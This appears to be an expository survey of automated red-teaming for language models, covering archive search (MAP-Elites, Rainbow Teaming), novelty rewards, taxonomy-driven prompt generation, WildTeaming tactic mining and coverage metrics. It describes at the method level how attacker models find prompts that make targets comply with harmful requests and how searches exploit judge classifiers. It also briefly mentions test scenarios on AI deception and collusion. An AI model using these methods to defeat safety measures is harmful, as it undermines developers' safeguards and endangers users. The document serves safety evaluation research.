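# Automated red-teaming that searches for diverse failures: archives, novelty rewards and the measurement of coverage

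## Failure regions, test sets and the search for novelty

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it. A large language model responds to text with text, so an attack on one is usually a prompt, the text that a user types. The attack succeeds if the model produces something its developers want it to refuse, such as a plan for a fraud. Human testers do this work before a model's release, but they are slow and expensive, and since 2022 researchers have also trained other language models to write the attacks. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues observed in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) that attackers trained this way tend to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. Diversity-driven red-teaming tries to correct this by rewarding the variety of the failures found as well as their severity.

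### The parts of a test

The target model is the model under test. The attacker, which can be a fixed procedure or a second language model, writes the test prompts, and a judge scores how unsafe each response is. People are the most trusted judges, but a large test needs thousands of verdicts, so most studies use a classifier or another language model. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 7,000 human verdicts to check such automatic judges. After training on enough human labels, fairly small models agreed with people over 80 per cent of the time. That is good enough for many comparisons, but an attacker can still earn reward for responses that a person would judge harmless.

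The attack success rate is the share of a given set of attack prompts that draw a response the judge labels unsafe. If 60 of 200 prompts draw an unsafe response, the rate is 30 per cent. This rate applies only to those prompts, that target and that judge, and changing any of them can change it.

Researchers also need to know how alike two prompts are, and one way is to compare their wording. The BLEU score measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against all the others and averages the results, so a low value means varied wording. However, it misses similarities in meaning. For example, "How do I reset my router?" and "Which steps restore the factory settings of a home wifi box?" have no two-word sequence in common, though both are requests for the same thing.

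Embeddings are meant to catch such cases. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine of the angle between them is a·b / (|a| |b|). Embedding distance is usually one minus this cosine, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Some researchers halve it, as Shelar and Desell (2026) do in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, so distances from different papers are not always on the same scale.

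### What a large test set leaves out

A safety test set is a fixed list of prompts, so everyone can run it and compare results, but sorting the prompts reveals a weakness. For example, each prompt in an invented set of 400 could be filed by two features, its risk and its style. These features are called descriptors, and one combination of their values, such as fraud with role play, is called a cell.

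| Risk | Command | Question | Role play | Persuasion | Slang | Misspelling | Translation | Cipher | Jargon | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| System intrusion | 34 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 30 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sexual content | 26 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Violence | 22 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
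| Drugs | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 14 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal cruelty | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 400 prompts average four to a cell, but 31 of the 100 cells are empty and another 20 hold exactly one prompt. The empty cells are mainly due to the uneven spread of the prompts. If each prompt were equally likely to land in any cell, only about two cells would be empty. Adding prompts from the same source fills the gaps slowly. A cell that receives an average of one prompt in a thousand has a 0.67 probability of being empty after 400 prompts and a 0.14 probability after 2,000.

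Now suppose that the target fails on 12 of the 400 prompts, an overall failure rate of 3 per cent. That rate is a weighted average over cells:

overall rate = Σ (n_c / N) · f_c

Here N is the number of prompts in the set, n_c the number in cell c, and f_c the share of those on which the target fails. An empty cell has weight zero, so a target that refuses every translated request about self-harm and one that complies with every such request would both score 3 per cent. A failure region is a set of related inputs on which the target often fails, and a whole region can lie inside an empty cell. A cell with one prompt is little better than an empty one. If the target fails on half of all possible prompts in a cell, a single prompt has a one in two chance of missing the problem, while ten independent prompts have about a one in a thousand chance of all missing it.

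Real test sets are uneven in this way. Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 risk categories and found that self-harm appeared about a third as often as fraud. Style was uneven too. AdvBench, a widely used set, phrases every prompt as a command. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes a similar pattern across benchmarks, with the most visible ones clustered around canonical risks or risks that were easy to study. The weights do not match real use either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content is more than a hundred times as common as self-harm (about 5.9 per cent of queries compared with about 0.05 per cent).

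Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They classed 170 (81 per cent) as tests whose risks and triggers were both set in advance. Another 33 searched for new instances of risks that researchers already understood, and only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out. Because 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of tests passed or failed, readers usually could not tell from the headline score whether a benchmark had failed to cover some type of failure.

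One remedy is to build a balanced set by hand. Xie and colleagues wrote or collected ten prompts for each of 44 risk categories, then rewrote each prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. This added 8,800 prompts to the original 440, with ten for each combination of category and rewriting. The rewrites were useful because models that refused a request in one form often complied with it in another. But the designers had to choose every category and rewriting beforehand, and published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using fixed suites for comparison and a red-team system alongside them to find new failures.

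### Why a search for success does not fill the gaps

An automated attacker can write far more prompts than any team, but whether it reaches the empty cells depends on the reward. Many attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that high-reward outputs become more likely. In red-teaming, the attacker writes a prompt x and the target returns a response y. The judge then supplies the reward R(y), and training increases the average of R(y).

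Suppose an attacker is rewarded only for success and has two kinds of attack, one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If it uses the better kind with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The best policy therefore never uses the other kind, although half of those prompts would have exposed a failure. If the success rates were equal, every mixture would earn the same reward, so the attacker would have no incentive to use both kinds evenly, and training would reinforce whichever kind it happened to find early.

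Hong and colleagues explain the repetition roughly as follows. Maximising reward drives the policy towards the same few prompts, and nothing in the objective rewards it for trying new ones. Most such training also penalises the attacker for straying from ordinary language, which keeps it from writing gibberish. Raising that penalty makes the prompts more varied but the attacks much less successful, because it holds the attacker close to a model that was never good at attacking. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that the prompts of an attacker rewarded only for success became less varied even as its success rate rose.

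### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

The idea of rewarding novelty in a search came from evolutionary computation, a family of methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, select some as parents, and alter them at random to make the next generation. Selection usually uses a fitness function, a score for how close a candidate comes to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that a fitness function can mislead a search, because the steps that eventually lead to a solution may score worse than a dead end. They called such problems deceptive and proposed dropping the goal from the selection rule.

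Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how far its behaviour lies from behaviour already seen:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over the k nearest neighbours μ_i of x

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. A high ρ means that x lies in a sparse region of the behaviour space. Candidates with ρ above a threshold enter the archive, which records the behaviours already found and lowers the scores of later candidates that behave similarly.

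Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. A small, evolved neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. The experiment compared three ways of scoring the networks and kept everything else the same. The first scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. The second ignored the goal and scored novelty, measured by how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots. The third assigned scores at random, to check that novelty search was more than random wandering. The mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal, and on the harder map a robot had to pass through areas much farther from the goal before it could reach it.

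| Map and selection rule | Runs that solved the maze, out of 40 | Average evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium, fitness | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium, random | 21 | not given |
| Hard, novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard, fitness | 3 | not given |
| Hard, random | 4 | not given |

On the hard map, selecting for progress toward the goal did no better than selecting at random. A later passage in the paper reports four successful fitness runs, but the conclusion is the same. Plots of the robots' final positions show that the fitness runs piled up in dead ends, while the novelty runs spread through the maze, which explains the result.

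Some follow-up runs matter more for red-teaming than the main result. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that a robot could wander into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 runs out of 100 and fitness-based search in 2. Outside the walls, a robot could always end up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. The space of possible prompts looks more like this open maze than the closed one, because there is endless strange text that exposes no failure. Another set of runs overlaid the closed maze with a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even a grid of 16 squares, the worst of the 24 grids they tried, needed only about three times as many evaluations as the original method. A coarse description of behaviour can therefore be enough, provided that it still distinguishes behaviours that are very different.

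### Putting quality back

Novelty search ignores whether a solution is good or bad. A tester needs that distinction, because a novel prompt that the target handles safely is not a failure. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) sets out a framework for algorithms that seek quality as well as diversity. They look for a collection of solutions that differ as much as possible in chosen features, each as good as it can be. The experimenter divides the space of behaviours into niches that together cover it, and the search tries to raise the best score within every niche, treating all niches as equally important.

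In quality-diversity search, a candidate competes only with others that behave like it, so a weak solution in an unexplored niche survives until a better one of the same kind replaces it. A search that only adds novelty to a global score still drifts towards the niches where high scores come easily. MAP-Elites, the version of quality-diversity search that red-teaming researchers later adopted, limits competition by keeping the best solution in each cell of a grid.

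The choice of features can determine whether such a search succeeds. Pugh and colleagues ran robots through mazes with several routes to the goal and described their behaviour either by where the robot ended or by the compass direction it mostly faced during each fifth of its run. On the two harder mazes, searches for variety in facing direction alone made significantly less progress towards the goal than plain fitness search, while searches that used final position did significantly better than fitness search. Some of the best collections came from using both descriptions, with final position helping the search get through the maze and facing direction recording the variety the experimenters wanted. Risk category and attack style are like facing direction in that testers choose them because they want variety in them. It remains an empirical question whether seeking that variety also leads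 a search to failures.

### Three aims under one name

Research on diverse red-teaming has at least three goals: more varied wording, more kinds of failure, and wider coverage of the input space. Progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

Varied wording is the easiest kind of variety to produce and measure, but it is the weakest evidence that the failures themselves differ. Self-BLEU measures variety in the words, and embedding distance measures something closer to meaning. Shelar and Desell note that prompts with no words in common may be functionally equivalent. Their experiments also show that a raw count of prompts or groups is a poor measure of diversity. They compared searches that sort similar prompts into groups, and two of these had the same median score, 0.80, for their 50 best prompts. In the top band of scores, one search had 21 groups of prompts on 20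 different topics, while the other had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt.

To repair a model, a developer needs to know the kinds of failure it has. Measuring these means counting the distinct risks or techniques with which an attack succeeded, so paraphrases don't raise the count. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, defines coverage this way, as the share of units in a taxonomy that yield at least one success. An attacker that breaks many scenarios with one technique gets a high success rate and low coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* counts how many of six threat categories a search has activated, a far coarser scale on which a search reaches full coverage much sooner. Hong and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the whole unmeasured range of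 prompts that would make the target fail, and they warn that a small set of very dissimilar prompts can look diverse while missing most of that range.

Examining more of the input space is a separate achievement, because it includes testing places where the target holds up. A search that tries ten serious attacks in each of the 100 cells above and finds failures in three has found few kinds of failure, but it has produced evidence about the 31 cells that were blank. From here on, unqualified "coverage" means the share of a stated set of cells in which the search has tested at least one prompt on the target. Counting only cells where the target failed, or where the score passed some threshold, gives a stricter measure, and the two can differ widely for the same search.

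## Generating tests from a taxonomy of risks and styles

The simplest way to fill gaps in a test set is to make a taxonomy, an organised list of the risks and styles to test, and have a language model write prompts for each combination of risk and style. This requires no training or reward.

### From categories to prompts

The tester first chooses the dimensions along which prompts should differ, such as risk, style or language, and defines each value, because a bare label such as "fraud" doesn't make clear whether tax evasion counts. A language model then writes prompts for each combination of values, and filters remove duplicates and off-topic prompts. Finally, the tester runs the remaining prompts on the target and passes the responses to a judge.

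Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this approach, AI-assisted red-teaming (*AART*), at Google for product teams without machine-learning specialists. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical English text generator with users worldwide, whose developers worried most about requests for help with dangerous or illegal activities. They asked a language model for three lists: harmful activities, formats of written text, and regions of the world. For each activity, they ran a prompt generator twice, each time with three random formats and three random regions. It also had to explain why each prompt was harmful and how the prompt suited the region and format. These explanations also served as labels, so the team could check the mix of prompts without further annotation. The process produced 3,269 prompts.

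To compare this set with others, Radharapu and colleagues counted keywords from the three lists and divided by the number of prompts. AART scored 0.38 for activities, 0.15 for formats and 0.41 for regions. A set of almost 39,000 prompts by human red-teamers at Anthropic scored 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02. A gap was almost certain, because the keywords came from AART's own lists and the human testers had worked from other instructions. A more informative comparison is with a second automated generator, which was told only to ask about dangerous or illegal activities and scored 0.21 for activities and zero for regions. The model did not vary the region unless asked. These figures describe only the prompts, so they do not show whether AART finds more failures.

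Asking for variety did not produce an even spread. Five regions accounted for 53 per cent of all mentions of a region. How-to guides made up 5 per cent of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared once each. In a hand check of 120 prompts, 99 per cent referred to the requested activity and 97 per cent to the region, but only 85 per cent to the format. The model often wrote a plain question about how to get away with something when the instructions called for a particular kind of document. A tester therefore has to check that each prompt belongs in its cell before counting the cell as covered.

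The lists also need checking. Radharapu and colleagues describe human review as critical in real use, but they left their own lists unedited to show the raw output. Their list of harmful activities included circuses and landfills, and one of the "formats" was a stray sentence in which the model introduced more examples.

### How many combinations there are

The lists in that demonstration held about 70 activities, 74 formats and 26 regions, or roughly 135,000 combinations. At one combination per prompt, 3,269 prompts can cover at most 2.4 per cent of them.

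Shorter lists have the same problem. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, has 14 risk categories. Combining them with 11 attack styles gives 14 × 11 = 154 cells, which a team could easily fill. Adding 20 languages and five conversation lengths gives 154 × 20 × 5 = 15,400 cells. At ten prompts per cell, the team would have to generate, run and judge 154,000 prompts.

Software testers handle this growth with covering arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) explains that a covering array of strength λ is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any λ of the factors. In its example, two factors have three values each and two have two values each. Nine tests cover every permitted pair of values, while testing every full combination could take up to 36 tests.

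Strength two is also called pairwise coverage. For the four factors above, the two longest lists, 20 languages and 14 risks, determine the size of the smallest possible set. Every language has to appear with every risk, and each prompt has only one of each, so the set needs at least 20 × 14 = 280 prompts. That number is also enough, because the tester can rotate the styles and lengths through the 280 prompts so that all the other pairs appear too.

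| Guarantee | Fewest prompts | Share of the 15,400 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every value appears | 20 | 0.1% |
| Every pair of values appears | 280 | 1.8% |
| Every triple of values appears | 3,080 | 20% |
| Every combination appears | 15,400 | 100% |

The 280 prompts cover every pair. If the target fails on every fraud request in Swahili, whatever the style or length, at least one prompt will trigger the failure. But *TestifAI* (2026) points out that a pairwise array leaves the factors outside each pair unconstrained. Suppose the target fails only when a fraud request is in Swahili and uses role play. The set contains exactly one fraud prompt in Swahili, which has one of 11 styles, so the chance that it uses role play is about one in 11. If the failure also requires a particular conversation length, the chance that this prompt triggers it falls to one in 55.

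Some pairs get only one prompt, so the tests can miss even a failure that depends on a single pair if it is intermittent. Pairwise coverage is therefore a good first pass over a large space, but weak evidence that any given pair is safe.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides up the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, makes this point about changes to the image and changes to the text. If each is treated as one factor, the tester must cover every combination of the two, while splitting each into a type and a level allows a smaller set with a weaker guarantee. In the example above, merging risk and style into one factor with 154 values raises the pairwise minimum to 154 × 20 = 3,080 prompts. The larger set is still "pairwise" even though it includes every triple of risk, style and language, so a claim of pairwise coverage means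 little without the list of factors.

### Tactics taken from real conversations

A team that writes its own list of styles will mostly include those it already knows. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a list built from chat logs instead. The researchers took single-turn exchanges that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They ran the prompts on a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics, or ways of presenting a request meant to make a model more likely to comply.

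GPT-4 then extracted the underlying request from each prompt in the full collection, identified the known tactics and defined any new ones. Different names often had the same meaning, so the researchers used embeddings of the definitions to sort the 105,438 tactics into 5,688 groups.

This is far more than the 162 groups they found in prompts from PAIR, an automated attacker that revises its prompts by trial and error. But they had almost 17,000 prompts from users and only 400 from PAIR, and a larger sample usually contains more groups. The average number of tactics per prompt differed much less, at 6.3 for users and 4.6 for PAIR.

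To generate an attack, WildTeaming draws a few tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One filter rejects rewrites that have lost the original topic, and another rejects those that have become harmless. Against Vicuna-7B, an open model, the filters cut the average number of attempts per success from 3.6 to 2.5 but did not change the share of requests that eventually succeeded, which was 95.1 per cent.

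The main experiment used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. It measured how often a method found at least one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks on the same request within 30 attempts, then averaged the five rates. Two attacks counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming and PAIR found at least one success for similar shares of requests (93.1 and 94.3 per cent), but WildTeaming averaged 88.1 and PAIR 59.5. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from templates that people wrote, found at least one success for 89.3 per cent of requests but averaged 19.4. A method that always found one attack and never a second would average 20, so AutoDAN rarely found a second. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming averaged 60.1 and PAIR 44.9.

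Random combination was enough to produce several different attacks on the same request, but many attempts go to combinations that are unlikely to work. This inefficiency matters more as targets become harder to break.

### Letting results choose the next combination

The WildTeaming data include about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, so there are more than 8 trillion possible instructions that combine one request with two tactics. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the results of earlier attacks to choose which instructions to try.

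Each round starts with 500 random combinations. A small neural network takes the embeddings of the request and tactics in each one and estimates the reward μ that it would earn from the judge. The program also computes an uncertainty σ, which is larger for combinations unlike those already tried. It then draws a random score for each combination:

score ~ N(μ, σ²)

This is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The program gives the highest-scoring combination to the attacker, which writes a prompt from it. The target responds, the judge scores the response, and the program updates the network with the result. If the attack succeeds, the program excludes that exact combination from later rounds.

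Choosing by random draws in this way is called Thompson sampling. It tries uncertain options without testing them all equally. Suppose a familiar combination has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, while an unfamiliar one has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.3. The unfamiliar one gets the higher score about a quarter of the time. If further trials leave its μ at 0.3 but reduce its σ to 0.05, it gets the higher score only about once in 400 draws. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so each result also changes the estimates for related combinations. This is how 10,000 rounds can guide a choice among trillions of combinations.

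Zymet and colleagues compared random selection with two versions of their method. One version used a high uncertainty setting, which encourages exploration, and the other used a low setting, which favours combinations that already look promising. Each run had 10,000 rounds.

| Target | Selection | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Different requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,521 | 2,408 |
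| Mistral-7B | High uncertainty | 36.3% | 3,626 | 3,021 |
| Mistral-7B | Low uncertainty | 56.7% | 5,673 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 8.8% | 876 | 864 |
| Llama-3-70B | High uncertainty | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Llama-3-70B | Low uncertainty | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,830 | 1,763 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | High uncertainty | 24.7% | 2,465 | 2,240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Low uncertainty | 55.8% | 5,579 | 1,900 |

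Feedback raised the success rate on all three targets, but the additional successes did not always include many more distinct requests. Against Llama-3-70B, the low setting produced 3,624 more successes than random selection but only 188 more distinct requests. The high setting produced 676 more successes and 457 more distinct requests. The successful requests were also more alike under the low setting, with an average embedding similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the other two methods. However, the low setting succeeded with more tactics than random selection did, 2,933 compared with 876.

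This pattern makes sense because the judge's reward has no term for variety. The method gets its variety from the uncertainty and from the ban on repeating a successful combination, and the ban still allows the same request with a different tactic. A team that wants many examples of a known weakness might prefer the low setting, while one that wants to know how many kinds of request get through should prefer the high one.

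After training against Mistral-7B, the network also outperformed random selection against Llama-3-70B without further training. Its success rates were 18.4 per cent in its high setting and 25.4 per cent in its low setting, compared with 8.8 per cent for random selection. Zymet and colleagues also report success on 93.4 per cent of HarmBench requests against Llama-3-70B, but they count a request as successful if any of up to 150 attempts worked. All the targets were open models, and one classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the main runs. An adaptive search, unlike random selection, may also concentrate on topics where the judge wrongly labels harmless responses as unsafe.

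### Scenarios written from a description of a behaviour

Some failures, such as deception during a long task, are hard to test with a single prompt, so testers list behaviours and have a model write whole scenarios. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools the target calls, and a judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions. Each run starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and what to look for. The first release included 111 seeds, which provide most of the variety. Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch but could turn one seed into a set of variants.

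Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, including some on collusion between AI agents. To write more, Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely from real incidents and safety research, drafting several seeds for each idea, dropping the redundant ones, and trying the rest on a few models. It also warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly trigger the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Like the overall failure rate in the previous section, such a score changes with the mix of tests, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

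*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of one behaviour. A model writes an account of the behaviour and how it might appear, then invents scenarios to draw it out. An agent acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The tester controls variety with a single number, the diversity setting. For 50 scenarios at a setting of 0.2, the model invents 0.2 × 50 = 10 base scenarios and writes four variants of each. Another model rated the diversity of whole suites without knowing the setting, and its ratings rose with the setting.

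Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and separately ran five variants of each of ten base scenarios. In both cases, scores hardly varied for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and varied most for those in between. This suggests that variants are much like repeats of the same test, so 50 runs at a setting of 0.2 may be closer in breadth to ten tests than to 50.

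The choice of model also affects the mix. In one experiment, several models each wrote 100 questions to test for political bias, and the questions were classified as requests for opinions, policy questions or cultural questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. No configuration produced many cultural questions, a gap that a quota for each category would have closed. The third version of Petri incorporates Bloom, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation.

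### Failures that no category names

A taxonomy directs the search only to the kinds of failure it lists. If a kind is missing, every cell can be full without a single prompt that tests for it. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that AART may overlook new forms of attack, such as prompt injection. Adding languages or conversation lengths multiplies the number of cells but adds no new risks. Archives that keep the strongest attack in each cell often use the same fixed categories, so they have the same limitation.

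A search that uses feedback is still limited to the list of categories it starts from. Zymet and colleagues sorted the successful requests from one of their runs into 14 topics, which matched the categories WildTeaming had already described. Their search found the weak points within that list more efficiently but could not extend it. For this reason, they see value in methods that learn tactics from scratch.

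Testers can add categories to a taxonomy from data. WildTeaming found tactics that earlier work had not systematically documented, such as hiding a harmful request in humour. AART lets a team add categories for weaknesses that earlier evaluations exposed, and Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seeds to Petri. *RACC* (2026) bases its categories on which pairs of safety-related concepts become active together inside a model as it processes a test set.

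Taking tactics from chat logs is a good answer to the objection that a list can never grow, but this data has gaps too. WildTeaming kept a prompt only if OpenAI's filter flagged the prompt or the response and the prompt then succeeded against one small model. The collection would therefore miss tactics that escaped the filter or that work only on more capable models. Chat logs also contain only what people have already tried.

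How much this matters depends on what the tester is looking for. In the invented test set in the previous section, the cell for translated requests about self-harm was empty, although both categories were on the list. A tester could fill that cell by writing the prompts, without discovering a new kind of failure. A taxonomy is well suited to filling such gaps, but much less suited to finding failures that nobody has thought to name.

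## Keeping the strongest attack found for each risk and style

A taxonomy can supply a prompt for every cell, but the first prompt a model writes for a cell may be too weak to expose a failure that exists there. An archive search returns to the same cells many times and keeps the strongest prompt found for each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language models by adapting MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune had tested on neural networks and soft robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

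### The MAP-Elites algorithm

The user of MAP-Elites picks a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For a robot, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, and the search looks for the fastest robot in each cell.

```
start with an empty grid
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for the first G rounds:
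        x' = a random solution
    in every later round:
        x  = the elite of a randomly chosen filled cell
        x' = a randomly altered copy of x
    c = the cell that matches the measured features of x'
    p = the performance of x'
    if cell c is empty, or p beats the score of its elite:
        store x' and p in cell c
return the grid
```

Every elite is equally likely to become a parent, so a slow robot that is the best of its kind has as many offspring, on average, as the fastest robot in the grid. A new candidate competes only with the occupant of the cell where it lands. The search cannot pick that cell in advance, because a robot's height and weight depend on its whole design, so it has to alter a design and measure the result before assigning it to a cell.

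Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and detect whether a pattern appears in both the left and the right half. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks and filled more cells than a standard evolutionary search, random sampling, or a form of novelty search in which similar candidates compete. Its single best network even outperformed the best one from the standard search. However, the paper was a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo all the experiments.

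The ancestry of the elites suggests why the method works. Most had parents in nearby cells, but longer lines of descent moved across the grid. The best network of one kind could therefore lead to a much better network of another kind. A search that keeps only the best networks overall discards these intermediate solutions, known as stepping stones.

Some cells may stay empty, either because no solution has that combination of features or because the search failed to find one. The grid alone does not show which explanation is right.

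Researchers used MAP-Elites for something close to red-teaming well before they applied it to language models. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) lists producing images that fool neural networks among the algorithm's early uses.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

In the main safety experiment, the grid had ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The risks were violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. The styles were slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, was both attacker and judge, with different instructions for each job.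 To start the archive, the attacker wrote prompts for the risk categories from scratch and then rewrote them in the attack styles.

Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. **Sample a parent.** The program picks a stored prompt, with all of them equally likely. Suppose it comes from the cell for criminal planning with role play.
2. **Choose a destination cell.** The program favours cells whose elites are weak. Suppose it picks fraud with misspellings.
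3. **Mutate once per feature.** The attacker rewrites the parent so that it concerns fraud, then rewrites the result so that it contains misspellings.
4. **Drop near-copies.** If the BLEU score between the candidate and its parent is 0.6 or more, the program discards the candidate.
5. **Query the target.** The target model responds to the candidate.
6. **Compare the candidate with the elite.** The judge reads the new response beside the one stored for the elite, without seeing either prompt, and picks the more harmful. If the cell is empty, the program skips this step and stores the candidate.
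7. **Replace the elite or keep it.** If the new response wins, the candidate takes over the cell. Otherwise the elite stays.

Step 2 needs a number for how weak each elite is. The program uses the probability F that Llama Guard, the safety classifier, assigns to the elite's response being unsafe. This number affects only the choice of cell and plays no part in the comparison in step 6. A rule that matches the description is

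p(z) ∝ e^(−F(z)/t)

where p(z) is the probability of choosing cell z and t is a temperature, which the experiment set at 0.1. A low temperature makes the preference for weak cells strong. If 99 cells have F = 0.9 and one has F = 0.1, the program picks the weak cell about 97 per cent of the time.

The formula lacks the minus sign in both the paper and Samvelyan's later thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). As written, it would pick that weak cell about once in 300,000 draws. Both texts describe a bias towards low scores, so the omission is probably a notation error, but anyone who copies the pseudocode should check the sign.

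### Why the cell comes before the prompt

MAP-Elites generates a candidate and then determines which cell of the archive it belongs in. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell first, for three reasons. Sorting prompts after writing them requires a classifier to identify their risk and style, and classifiers make mistakes. An attacker that isn't given a category also drifts towards the easiest ones and may neglect others entirely. Finally, choosing the cell first lets the program focus on the weak parts of the archive.

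The disadvantage is that the label records what the program requested, which may differ from what the attacker wrote, as it sometimes did in AART. Rainbow Teaming does not check the labels during the search, so if the attacker ignores the instruction to use slang, the program still files the prompt under slang.

The final evaluation tested whether attacks matched their risk label, but not their style label. An attack counted as a success only if Llama Guard classified the response as violating the risk category of the attack's cell. By this measure, 95 per cent of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded.

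Choosing the cell first also changes what a full grid means. In the robot example, filling the cell for tall, light robots shows that such a robot exists. In Rainbow Teaming, the first candidate that passes the similarity filter fills an empty cell, regardless of its content or the target's response. A full grid therefore shows that the search tried at least one prompt labelled for each cell, but the scores are needed to tell whether any of those prompts worked.

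### Why the judge compares two responses

Samvelyan and colleagues compared responses directly, although it would be simpler to score each one and keep the prompt with the higher score. They argued that language models agree with people more often when comparing two responses than when grading one. They also pointed out that if the score has a fixed maximum, no later candidate can score higher than an elite that has reached it.

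One version of the search replaced an elite whenever Llama Guard gave the new response a higher probability of being unsafe. Its attack success rate was higher than that of the default version, which uses pairwise comparisons, when measured by Llama Guard but lower when measured by GPT-4. This suggests that the search exploited quirks of the classifier. Once the scores approached 1, its archive hardly changed, while the default version continued to replace elites.

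The evidence that model judges agree better with people when comparing two answers than when grading each separately is modest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared model verdicts with human ones on general chatbot answers. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time when it compared two answers and 60 per cent when it graded them separately. With ties excluded, both figures were 85 per cent. The study mostly did not address safety, and its best judge, GPT-4, was a stronger model than the Llama 2 judge in Rainbow Teaming.

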